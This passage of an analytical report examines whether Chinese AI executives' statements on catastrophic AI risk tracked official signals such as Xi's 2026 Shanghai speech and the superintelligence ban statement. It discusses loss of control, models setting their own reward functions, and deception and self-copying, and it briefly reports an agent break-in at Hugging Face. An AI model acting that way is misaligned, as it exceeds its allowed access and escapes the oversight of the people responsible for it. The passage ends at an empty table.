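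Zheng Nanning, the engineer who had lectured the Politburo in April, devoted one slide of his keynote to safety. He argued that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it was in charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that a company or country that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight.

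According to Concordia AI, Zheng had never spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before. He talked about loss of control three months after Xi called AI's risks unprecedented, which is the sequence the hypothesis predicts. But Zheng is an academic, and he attended the Politburo's meeting in April. He may have said the same thing there, in which case he was helping to shape the official view rather than responding to it.

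Foreign scientists made similar points. Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reported that Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to a cute tiger cub that will grow up. Hinton also met Chen Jining and a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts of those meetings don't specify which risks they discussed, though Hinton told the vice minister that AI "must remain under human control".

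MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in his keynote that AI already wrote 70% of the code at his company and did 90% of the data analysis. Zhang (2025) reported these figures in TMTPost as a sign that AI was becoming a core contributor to business. Because MiniMax develops AI models, this is AI helping to build AI, though people at the company still decide what to build and the system is far from running its own training. Yan presented the figures as progress, but a speaker who shared Zheng's concern could have used them as a warning. He may have said more about safety than TMTPost recorded, since news reports of keynotes tend to pick out striking numbers and MiniMax had joined the Seoul commitments five months earlier.

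Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Harry Shum, who had led AI research at Microsoft, agreed in an on-stage conversation that China and the United States had to cooperate to keep AI under human control. Like Zhang Ya-Qin the year before, they no longer ran the companies they were known for. The plainest warning that week from someone who did run a company came from StepFun's Zhu Yibo, who signed the IDAIS statement at a separate meeting before the conference.

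Safety had become more prominent on the main programme, but overall coverage had grown little. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 the year before, and WAIC had more than 100 smaller forums in all. The plenum and the April session both took place between the two conferences. Forum topics are a rough measure, since a speaker at a robotics forum can also discuss risk. But if the signals had led industry to voice a lot of concern it had been holding back, one might expect more than one extra forum.

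### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

On the opening day of the 2025 conference, the organisers published a plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation. The full text is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Seven of the proposals are mainly about matters such as innovation, computing infrastructure, data, energy and the role of the United Nations. The other six contain the main provisions on safety:

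- **Open source (5).** Open-source communities should have a compliance system and technical safety guidelines.
- **Standards (8).** Standards bodies should work faster on security, industry and ethics, with an emphasis on the role of companies.
- **Public services (9).** Governments should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in areas such as health care and education.
- **Safety governance (10).** Countries should assess risks in good time, manage AI by category and tier, build systems for testing it, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. They should also invest in making AI safer and easier to interpret, and explore ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.
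- **Capacity building (12).** Leading AI countries should help to build platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments.
- **Companies (13).** AI companies from different countries should talk to each other and cooperate on ethics and safety.

Shared testing and emergency response would matter a great deal if countries set them up, but the plan is much less specific about what they should test for. Its introduction refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges", the same phrase Xi used with the Politburo in April, but the plan doesn't mention weapons, loss of control, AGI or superintelligence. A company leader could endorse all 13 proposals while talking about risk only in general terms.

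The last proposal addresses companies directly, which the Third Plenum's clause did not. The Action Plan encourages them to discuss safety with foreign competitors, much as version 1.0 of TC260's Framework had done ten months earlier. An executive could have cited this sentence as official support for talking to OpenAI about dangerous models.

The World AI Conference, not the central government, issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. The plan has no deadlines and puts no agency in charge of carrying it out, and Concordia AI considered its practical impact uncertain for these reasons. Because the foreign ministry published it, the plan is an official position, but it is mainly a diplomatic one and is not legally binding on anyone in China.

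Xi's speech a year later suggests that the plan wasn't a high priority. He listed China's contributions since his 2023 initiative, including a UN resolution, a plan for AI capacity building, an initiative on AI+ cooperation and the new World AI Cooperation Organization, but didn't mention the Action Plan. Li had proposed the organisation at the same conference where the plan was published. By July 2026 it had 29 founding members and a headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi said of it that the "vision from one year ago is now a reality".

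Scholars paid the plan more attention. A team at Fudan University used it as the starting point for a report on the following year, Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*. No Chinese AI executive is known to have cited the plan in the rest of 2025. This is only moderate evidence that executives ignored it, because a brief mention at an industry forum might never have reached the news. But Alibaba's Eddie Wu, the sort of person the plan's last proposal was meant for, didn't use the plan's safety language in his September speech.

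### Xi comes to Shanghai

Xi attended WAIC for the first time on 17 July 2026. The host of the Sinica Podcast called his address by far his most extensive public statement on AI (*Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech*, 2026). The full text was public the same day, which made the address a different kind of signal from the April 2025 session.

Xi had begun to sound more worried about AI before he got there. In a speech to scientists on 8 July, he called it an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it already is.

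Early in his Shanghai speech, Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". The second of his four main points was about risk, and repeated the April 2025 formula on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". The sentence analysts noticed most came near the end. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the official English version, calls for people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

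The Chinese sentence is slightly stronger because it says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against 失控 (loss of control). In the English version, the speed of progress is closer to background. Neither version specifies who might lose control, or of what. In context, the phrase almost certainly means people losing control of AI, which could cover anything from a malfunctioning power grid to a system that resists being switched off.

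Readings of the sentence varied widely. MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to restrict the development of superintelligence, took it to mean that AI "could escape human control". In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the conference, called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. He quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

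Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies was more cautious in DigiChina's collection of responses. She thought Xi probably meant AI systems going wrong, and that his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks might show concern about flaws in the models themselves. But she did not think the speech established that China's leaders worry about what foreign safety researchers call misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had used "human control" in a wider sense that included preserving people's judgement and power.

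Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, attributed the timing to progress in Chinese models. She wrote that decision makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged behind. Now that the models are close to the best in the world, she argued, a government that wants to lead internationally has to engage with other countries' concerns. If she is right, this progress changed what Xi said, and it could have independently changed what executives said at the same time.

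Arcesati's reading seems the safest. MIRI's paraphrase presents a call for precautions as a prediction. One can reasonably infer that Xi considers loss of control possible, since he wants measures against it, but he didn't describe how it might happen or how bad it would be.

### Did company speakers take up the phrase?

Xi's words were new, distinctive and widely reported, so it would have been easy to tell if business leaders had repeated them. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026), compiled for Yicai, collects the views on Chinese AI that nearly 30 Chinese and foreign business leaders gave on the same day. None of the reported remarks mentions loss of control.

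They echoed plenty of other official language:

- The head of Keenon Robotics proposed a safety assessment framework for humanoid robots under the World AI Cooperation Organization, which had only just come into existence.
- The chair of the software company Intsig spoke of "openness for good" and "compliance for win-win". Xi had talked about AI for good and about openness and win-win development.
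- The head of Haizhi Technology called for "new quality productive forces", a favourite slogan of Xi's.
- Two others used the phrase "intelligent partner", from the conference's official theme.

Zhipu, the only leading developer of frontier models in the collection, said that AI competition isn't a zero-sum game and that true security comes from openness, not isolation. This fits both Xi's support for open source and the interests of a company that gives its models away and wants foreigners to keep using them. In 2024, Zhipu's leaders had signed warnings about machines that seek power and deceive people, but here the company emphasized openness instead of repeating those warnings.

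The collection has limits. Most of the speakers sell robots, software or logistics, and a maker of delivery vans has little reason to discuss AI escaping human control. Yicai quoted only a sentence or two from each, and some had probably prepared their remarks before they heard Xi. But under the same constraints, executives still mentioned openness, win-win cooperation and the new organisation.

Private remarks support the same conclusion. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the conference for the Asia Society, reported that the leading Chinese labs generally treated safety as compliance and that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities". Developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. Several argued that American chip restrictions made AI less safe, because a lab short of computing power is more likely to test less thoroughly.

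In the same publication, Triolo described a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about safety, which seems to clash with Graylin's account because the two were mostly describing different people. Triolo's examples come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and other research and standards bodies, while Graylin was writing about companies and regulators. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), even Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had complained that June, in the CAC's magazine, that companies build models first and add safety guardrails later.

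Elsewhere at the conference, discussions of safety increasingly focused on agents. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, heard speakers at the smaller forums debate whether agents should be legally liable and whether humanoid robots should have lifelong ID numbers. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* found that governance and safety were prominent throughout the conference, and that concern was spreading from harmful content to agents that plan tasks and make decisions on their own. Executives could join the debate about agents without using Xi's phrase, so its absence doesn't mean they were silent about risk.

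Some companies changed their practices within a few months. By mid-October, Concordia AI had reported on a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance. Xi's speech may have encouraged both changes, and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may have too. The break-in became public soon after the conference and gave every developer a concrete example of AI getting out of control.

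## What founders of AGI start-ups said about its risks

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed an American nonprofit's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025. Zhipu has been trying to build AGI since 2019 and was preparing to go public at the time.

The founders of start-ups like Zhipu are a better test of openness about AGI's risks than the heads of Alibaba or Huawei, who can talk about cloud computing or chips instead. If a founder says he is building AGI but leaves out the dangers, the omission is harder to explain by the topic of the event, because he raised the subject himself.

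### Zhang Peng before October 2025

In 2024 Zhang gave a speech about the need for research on aligning superintelligent systems, according to the Future of Life Institute, citing the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. Developers align a model with their intentions partly by having people judge its answers, but this becomes less reliable as the answers get harder to check. A system far cleverer than its judges could learn to give answers that only look good to them.

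It is unclear whether Zhang used catastrophic-risk language, because the institute's one-line summary doesn't mention a harm, though anyone who wants this research presumably thinks a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous. The institute also gives only the year, so he may have spoken before or after the Third Plenum. The citation of 36Kr suggests a Chinese-speaking audience.

Zhang's statements to foreigners that year were blander. When the Seoul commitments came out in May 2024, the British government's announcement quoted him in English on the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" and on aligning AI with human values. He named no danger there either. On 4 July, at WAIC, he shared a panel with Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax. Wallstreetcn's *The commercial logic of "price war" for large models is not normal* (2024) led with Zhang's complaint that Chinese developers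 were undercutting each other unsustainably.

On 30 September 2025, as Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model, Zhang discussed superintelligence, which Sam Altman of OpenAI had just predicted could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang thought the concept too vague for a timeline, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025). He said AI might surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 but would probably still fall far short in many others. He did not mention risk in this forecast, but he signed the call for a prohibition 22 days later.

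### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The signatories want the ban on developing superintelligence to stay in place until most scientists agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist who helped start the IDAIS meetings.

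The demand itself doesn't describe a catastrophe. Still, people rarely ask for a ban on a whole technology to prevent a minor harm, and "controllably" suggests that they have loss of control in mind, so the statement belongs with catastrophic-risk language. ("Controllable" is also one of Xi's regular words for AI, but an American organisation published this text, so the echo is probably accidental.)

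The evidence that Zhang signed comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. Its newsletter lists a Peng Zhang among the AI company executives who signed, and its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) identifies him as the chief executive of Z.ai, Zhipu's newer name. The institute has an interest in an impressive list, but naming the wrong chief executive would be embarrassing and easy to expose, so he very probably did sign. Neither document gives his reasons.

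Zhang's signature is fairly easy to reconcile with Zhipu's business because the statement would prohibit only superintelligence, not AGI. Zhang had just said that AI in 2030 would probably still be worse than people in many areas, so he was supporting a ban on something he did not expect to sell soon. A ban could even help a company that is behind. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening, and a limit on the most advanced models would restrict Zhipu less than OpenAI. There is no evidence that Zhang reasoned this way, though.

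Zhipu still went ahead with its share sale after Zhang signed. It had filed documents in April 2025 that indicated plans for a mainland listing, and by 10 January 2026 it had gone public, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu's corporate communications did not discuss extreme risks, although its leaders were engaging with them more. The signature is therefore better evidence of Zhang's views than of the company's position.

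Zhang sounded much calmer in an interview with the founder of Xueqiu, a Chinese site for investors. Geopolitechs' translation, *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, is undated, but Zhang mentions foreign social-media users moving to a Chinese platform "last year". He probably meant the TikTok users who moved in January 2025, which would put the interview in 2026.

His interviewer asked whether people would lose their jobs as AI became more capable. Zhang replied that humans had never had to coexist with AI and didn't yet know how to do it harmoniously. He added that people had feared being replaced in earlier upheavals too, and that life had mostly improved. AI "may not be an absolute crisis", he said, and might even speed up human evolution. These remarks about risk are general and mild. The two also discussed AGI at length, but the transcript contains no mention of the prohibition Zhang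 had signed.

### Tang Jie and machines that train themselves

On 9 May 2024, two months before the plenum, ICLR, a large international conference on machine learning, included a talk about Zhipu's ChatGLM models. According to the abstract in ICLR's *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, the talk would cover the "opportunities, challenges, and risks of AGI". The abstract doesn't name the speaker, but English slides hosted by Tsinghua University (2024) suggest it was Tang. It also doesn't show which risks the speaker discussed, or for how long. Tang signed the IDAIS warning in Venice that September.

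Tang spoke very differently on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua co-hosted. He told Chinese researchers and executives that he wanted models to learn continuously, reflect on themselves and explain their own behaviour. He was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that they could become self-aware, and thought AI might one day be conscious.

In a fuller transcript, in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), Tang said he hoped for a new approach in which the machine would define its own training tasks and reward functions, the scores that a model learns to maximise during training. If a model writes its own reward function, people have less say over what it is trained to do, and this is one of the main ways researchers expect to lose control of AI. At WAIC six months earlier, Zheng Nanning, the Politburo's lecturer, had warned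 about AI running its own training.

Tang asked what the goal of an AI agent should be and how a group of agents could coordinate their goals. A safety researcher would ask the same questions, but Tang presented them as part of humanity's exploration of the unknown and named no danger in his keynote. The summit's closing speaker, the veteran Tsinghua scientist Zhang Bo, said that people want AI to take on ever more complex tasks but also fear that it may surpass them and become "a new kind of subject in its own right".

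Later in 2026 Tang announced a plan for reaching AGI. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* reports that one of its four goals is full self-training, in which AI systems create new knowledge by playing against each other. Another is "ultimate security governance", with constraints on the models that grow stronger as the models do. Tang probably thought the models' abilities were part of the problem, since the constraints are meant to keep pace with them, though "security" is presumably *anquan* again and could refer to hackers. He put the safeguard in the same plan as the self-training, which he had not done in his January keynote.

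### Yang Zhilin's conversation with his chatbot

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, mostly presented AGI as an opportunity in his early interviews in Chinese. He called it possibly "the most valuable endeavor of the next decade", as translated in AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*. In ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, an interviewer asks whether a model company should present itself as pursuing AGI or as building a hugely popular app. Yang answered that the way a company tells its story depends on how investors think. His answer is a reason to be cautious about what founders say about AGI, including their warnings.

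Yang also spoke at AGI-Next, mostly about training methods and long documents. Near the end he described a conversation with Kimi about whether to keep developing AGI. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, which reads like a machine translation, he says that AGI might let people explore the universe but "could also pose a threat to humanity". The reply was that AI could help with cancer, energy and social problems, and that giving up its development would mean giving up the upper limits of human civilisation.

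The next part of the transcript reads "my answer is that I would still choose to continue", which could be Yang's own view or Kimi's words as Yang read them out. ChinaTalk's summary attributes the argument to the conversation with Kimi. The difference matters less because Yang called the answer enlightening and then said he hoped to keep improving the models, up to "K100", over the next ten to twenty years.

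Yang was speaking in Chinese at a public event in Beijing, and he used this catastrophic-risk language to argue against slowing down. His argument is weak because he treats the choice as one between carrying on and giving up AGI for good, while the October statement is a call for developers to wait until certain conditions hold. He thought that people might manage the risks well because every technological breakthrough has had some, but he didn't explain how.

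His remark that AI might threaten humanity evidently drew little attention. Wallstreetcn introduced the transcript with six key points for investors, none of them about this risk. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) opened with the move from chatbots to agents and the gap with American models.

On 25 March Yang represented technology companies at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed event in Beijing. Li Wenyao of Huanqiu reported that Yang spoke about open-source AI and proposed replacing technical standards the industry had used for about ten years. The article's headline credited Yang with offering the world a Chinese solution.

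### MiniMax and the tsunami

MiniMax described AI improving itself and called it good news. Yan Junjie said at WAIC in July 2025 that AI wrote most of the company's code. In the first half of 2026, Mars Xue (2026), one of its vice presidents, went much further in an English talk at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum.

Xue showed the audience an AI-generated picture of a tsunami approaching a beach where many people had not yet noticed it. The wave represented models that can carry out whole tasks. Xue used the picture to convey how fast the market was growing and how excited MiniMax was to be part of it, rather than to warn about unemployment.

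MiniMax ranks AI on five levels, and Xue placed current models close to the third:

1. chatting and answering simple questions;
2. reasoning before answering;
3. planning a task and delivering the result, as agents do;
4. coming up with innovations;
5. running a complex organisation, like the chief executive of a corporate group.

According to Xue, a level-four model will first help to develop its successor. Xue thought that coding had passed the threshold for this "self-recursive" effect at the end of 2025 and expected office work to follow within one or two years. TC260 described the same effect in version 3.0 of its Framework that September and called for vigilance about whether people could control it. Xue called the effect "very exciting" and mentioned no danger, though the talk ended with a disclaimer that MiniMax's mission was to share the benefits of AI with everyone and not to become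 a superintelligent machine.

MiniMax and Zhipu both wrote about AI risks in the prospectuses for their share sales, but a prospectus is weaker evidence of a founder's views than an interview. A company must disclose anything that could seriously hurt its business and may face lawsuits if it leaves something out. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to include alarming possibilities whatever the founder thinks of them. Prospectuses also treat harm to others as a risk to the business. A model that helped someone commit a terrible crime would matter because of the fines and lost customers. The date of a prospectus depends on when the company needs money, so it would be a mistake to treat one as a response to whichever Party decision came before it.

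### Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun

In June 2024, Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan made the most extreme comparison of any of these founders, likening AGI to nuclear bombs as a possible cause of human extinction.

Kai-Fu Lee, the chief executive of 01.AI, discussed AI with Jiang Changjian, a scholar of AI governance, on a state broadcaster's streaming service on 4 February 2026. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026) describes it mainly as a conversation about agents for businesses, with 2026 as their "Year Zero". Jiang's institute, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, also published an outline of what appears to be the same dialogue. The outline mentions Geoffrey Hinton's concern about "AI runaway risks", probably a translation of 失控, and discusses how engineers could constrain AI. It suggests making models easier to explain and testing them in sandboxes, closed environments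 where they can't affect the outside world, "instead of lingering in fear".

These are the organisers' words, so they aren't evidence of what Lee thinks about loss of control, but they do suggest that the topic was acceptable on a programme from the state broadcaster. Xi had named loss of control over technology as a risk in a speech to the Politburo five days earlier, but the Party did not publish that speech until June. The organisers were therefore not following his lead, unless somebody had told them about the speech.

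StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in July 2025. Because other people signed the same text, it is weaker evidence of how he would describe the danger himself.

### Did foreigners hear something different?

The table gives the audience and language of each remark that founders and senior staff made in their own name, and the superintelligence statement.

| Date | Speaker | Audience and language | Risk language |
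|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Probably domestic, Chinese | Aligning superintelligence, harm unclear |
| 9 May 2024 | Probably Tang Jie, Zhipu | International researchers, English | "Risks of AGI", unspecified |
| May 2024 | Zhang Peng | Seoul summit, English | No harm named |
| June 2024 | Wang Xiaochuan, Baichuan | Domestic conference, Chinese | Catastrophic |
| 30 September 2025 | Zhang Peng | Press, language unclear | None |
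| 22 October 2025 | Zhang Peng | International statement, English | Catastrophic |
| 10 January 2026 | Tang Jie | Domestic summit, Chinese | None |
| 10 January 2026 | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | Domestic summit, Chinese | Catastrophic, as a reason to continue |
| Probably 2026 | Zhang Peng | Domestic investors, Chinese | General |
| First half of 2026 | Mars Xue, MiniMax | International forum, English | None |

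Founders do not appear to have saved their warnings for foreigners. Wang and Yang gave theirs in Chinese to domestic audiences, and Xue, who spoke English at an international forum, didn't mention danger. Zhipu is a partial exception. Zhang supported a prohibition in an American organisation's statement and then told Chinese investors that AI might not be an absolute crisis, but his speech on aligning superintelligence was apparently in Chinese.

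Foreigners seem to hear less about AGI in private. Western visitors who asked Chinese AI researchers about it in person kept hearing that the researchers wanted AI to replace them. Founders of robotics companies told the visitors that robots would solve the labour shortage. The visitors took this as caution around people who might write down what they heard. The researchers' reply may also have been a polite joke known across the industry. Either way, it contains neither a grand claim about AGI nor a warning about it, and a visitor who relied on such conversations would underestimate what the same people are willing to say on stage in China.

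The kind of occasion explains these differences better than the audience's nationality does. Zhang's most alarming statement was a text he signed alongside scientists, and his most reassuring remarks were to investors.

### Why Zhipu stands out

Zhipu's links to Tsinghua, where it began as a spin-off, plausibly explain why it was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. They are also consistent with the October statement, which Yao signed too. Zhang told Xueqiu that being at Tsinghua gave the company more exposure to academics abroad, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-2 was discussed more abroad than in China. By 2025 Zhipu had also taken part in the foreign dialogues, so the organisers of such a statement would have known whom to ask.

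University ties can't be the whole explanation, because Yang Zhilin also came from Tsinghua and shares much of Tang's background. He spoke at the same summit, yet mentioned the threat to humanity only to argue for pressing on. Personal conviction may explain some of the difference. Habit may too, since a chief executive who has already signed a call for red lines has less to lose by signing another statement.

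Zhipu also had a commercial reason to look responsible abroad. Its overseas revenue was starting to grow in 2025, and in June OpenAI had described the company as an extension of Beijing's efforts to spread Chinese AI. A signature alongside Bengio's and Hinton's might reassure foreign customers who had read that. However, supporting a ban would be an odd choice for a company that wanted only good publicity, since a promise to test its models carefully would have been enough.

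### How much room did the others have?

Zhang's case shows that the head of a Chinese AI company could publicly support a ban on superintelligence, keep his position and still go ahead with the company's share sale. According to ChinaTalk, Zhipu focuses on state customers, so it had more to lose from official disapproval than most start-ups. If any officials objected, their objections had no visible effect, and within three months of his signature Zhipu was publicly listed and hosting a summit with one of China's top universities.

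Other founders may not have had the same freedom. Officials knew Zhipu as a supplier and Tang as a Tsinghua professor, and might have tolerated his signature when they would have worried about one from a company they trusted less. One unpunished case can't rule this out. Wang's and Yang's remarks are better evidence, because they show that founders at two other companies also felt able to talk about extinction or a threat to humanity, at home and in Chinese. But neither man asked the state to prohibit anything, and a government that wants to lead in AI has little reason to object when a founder mentions the danger and promises to continue developing the technology.

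The missing signatures don't show that other Chinese founders were afraid to sign, either. The Future of Life Institute checked eight developers and found that the signatories included six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none of those companies' leaders. The heads of all three had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, so they were willing to discuss the danger in public, and they did not have to worry about the Communist Party's reaction. They still did not support a ban on what they were trying to build, and Chinese founders could have chosen not to sign for the same reason.

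## Did executives' risk language follow the signals?

Zhang Peng of Zhipu backed a ban on superintelligence 88 days after China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Eddie Wu of Alibaba gave a speech about superintelligence 60 days after the plan was published and mentioned no danger. Selected cases can support either view, so it helps to compare and count all of them.

### The cases compared

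For each main signal, the table gives the first known later statement that someone at a Chinese AI company made or signed in their own name about a harm AI might do. It leaves out company pledges, share prospectuses and remarks that mention safety without naming a harm.

| Signal | First personal remark about risk afterwards | Language | Wording echoed | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, July 2023 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu) and three others sign the Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Catastrophic | None | Invitation from scientists |
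| Global AI Governance Initiative and Bletchley Declaration, October–November 2023 | The same signatures | Catastrophic | Human control, loosely | Invitation from scientists |
| TC260's Basic Safety Requirements, 29 February 2024 | The same signatures, within two weeks | Catastrophic | Deception, self-copying, weapons, cyberattacks | A shared source abroad |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Tang Jie (Zhipu) signs in Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophic | None | His chief executive had already signed a similar text |
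| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | An Ant Group executive proposes "red lights" for AI, November 2024 | General at most | None clear | A state-run conference |
| Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, February 2025 | At DeepSeek, Chen Deli on jobs, November 2025 | General | None on jobs | Stronger models |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun) and Tian Tian (RealAI) sign in Shanghai, July 2025 | Catastrophic | None | Invitation from scientists; models caught deceiving people |
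| Action Plan, July 2025, and Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Zhang Peng signs the superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Catastrophic | "Controllably", probably by accident | An American campaign; his earlier signature |

The same four signatures fill the first three rows, because signals came about every two months and remarks much less often.

The closest match in wording is with a signal of low political rank, a TC260 technical document that warned about deception, self-copying, self-modification, malware and weapons. The red lines that Zhang signed within two weeks cover all of these and add power-seeking. Zhang's company, Zhipu, was listed among the organisations that drafted the TC260 document, so it may have helped write the signal that he appeared to follow. A common source seems more likely than copying in either direction, since scientists meeting near Oxford had called for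 red lines months before either text appeared.

The table makes the hypothesis look better supported than it is, because it lists only speeches that contained a warning. Wu's speech and the keynote that MiniMax's founder gave at the World AI Conference in July 2025 both came sooner after a signal than most of the remarks listed, but neither man mentioned a danger.

### How much echoing should one expect?

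Chinese companies can repeat the leadership's words quickly, as dozens of listed firms did with "common prosperity" in August 2021. Nothing similar is known to have followed the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety or Xi's phrase "unprecedented risks".

That silence is weaker evidence than it seems. Under 2% of the filings that Bloomberg surveyed contained the slogan, and at that rate we would expect none of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledges to echo official language. When those filings were made, the authorities were also cracking down on technology firms, which gave companies an urgent reason to display loyalty, whereas the safety clause did not threaten any particular company.

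Leaders of state-owned companies repeat official language much more, and slogans made up over 40% of the paragraphs in Gong and Sun's hand-coded sample. Founders of private start-ups have less reason to do this. Neither study looked at AI risk, so both give only a rough idea of how executives would repeat official language about it.

### The Future of Life Institute's reviews

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest edition of the nearest thing to an ongoing measure of what AI executives say about catastrophe. The institute is the American nonprofit that organised the superintelligence statement. Its reviewers consider how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders discuss catastrophic outcomes. They count interviews, blog posts, testimony and signed statements, but not technical papers or formal safety frameworks.

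| Company | July 2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Company and leaders do not discuss extreme risks | Researchers and policy staff "increasingly engaging" | Researchers and policy staff "engaging a little more" |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Company silent, but leaders have spoken and signed | Company silent, leaders "more actively engaging" | Unchanged |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | Company and leaders rarely engage | Unchanged |

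DeepSeek seems to improve from silence to engagement, but the 2026 edition only repeats the two appearances from autumn 2025, the panel on ethical guard rails and Chen Deli's forecast about jobs. Chen's talk counts because the institute's definition of catastrophe includes "societal-scale disruption". Under a definition limited to mass casualties and loss of control, DeepSeek might not have appeared to improve. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it could not consider Xi's speech in Shanghai that July or the risk policy DeepSeek published in December.

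The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 review wrongly described Zhang Peng as the only industry representative among the Chinese signatories of the Beijing red lines. ByteDance's head of research and the heads of RealAI and AsiaInfo also signed. Their names were on a published list, so reviewers who missed them could easily miss an executive's remark on a Chinese podcast too.

The institute also has a conflict of interest. It grades companies partly on whether their people signed its own statement, and it counts Zhang's signature again as evidence that Zhipu's leaders engage with extreme risks. Zhang was the only leader from the nine companies in the 2026 edition to sign. His signature can't have helped Zhipu much, since the company got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba and Elon Musk's xAI. The panel gives one grade for that whole area, so there is no separate score for risk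 talk to compare with the dates of official signals.

The reviews are more useful for comparing Chinese executives with Western ones. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, calls warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics". According to the Future of Life Institute, Sam Altman of OpenAI went from warning of human extinction to writing in 2025 that the arrival of superintelligence would be "impressive but manageable". Neither man needed the Communist Party's approval to say these things, so politics is only one possible reason when a Chinese founder plays down danger or changes his tone.

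### A search by keyword

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, instead searched for statements by subject. They started with 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, and used the results to choose further search terms, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They prioritized statements by officials and by academics who advise officials, and Durgin translated those that had no English version.

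In 2020 Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could end up fighting humans. In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. Fang wrote three years before the Interim Measures, so Chinese experts did not need the official signals since 2023 to raise the subject.

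None of the Chinese quotations comes from a serving company executive, while the American ones include Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Chinese executives may have been quieter, but the difference could also arise because the American quotations were chosen with a preference for statements made to government bodies, and the US Congress questions company heads in public much more than Chinese institutions do.

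Wasil and Durgin say their method was subjective and not comprehensive. They collected statements that acknowledged extreme risks but not ones that dismissed them, so their results can show that some people in China hold this view, but not how common it is or whether it is spreading. Their listed search terms also omit 失控 (loss of control), the word Xi later used. Measuring change would require choosing a list of executives in advance, collecting all their public remarks, and having people classify the remarks without seeing the dates.

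### Counting remarks in ninety-day windows

A much cruder test is possible with the remarks already known. If a signal makes executives more willing to talk about risk for about three months, their remarks should cluster in the 90 days after each signal.

Four signals suit this test because they have exact dates and their 90-day windows don't overlap: the Interim Measures (published 13 July 2023), the full text of the Third Plenum decision (21 July 2024), the Politburo session (25 April 2025) and the Action Plan (26 July 2025). The windows cover 360 of the 1,096 days from 2023 to 2025, or 33%. If the signals made no difference, about a third of the remarks would fall inside the windows.

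Eleven personal remarks from those years name a harm and have a usable date:

| Date | Speaker or signatory | Inside a window? |
|---|---|---|
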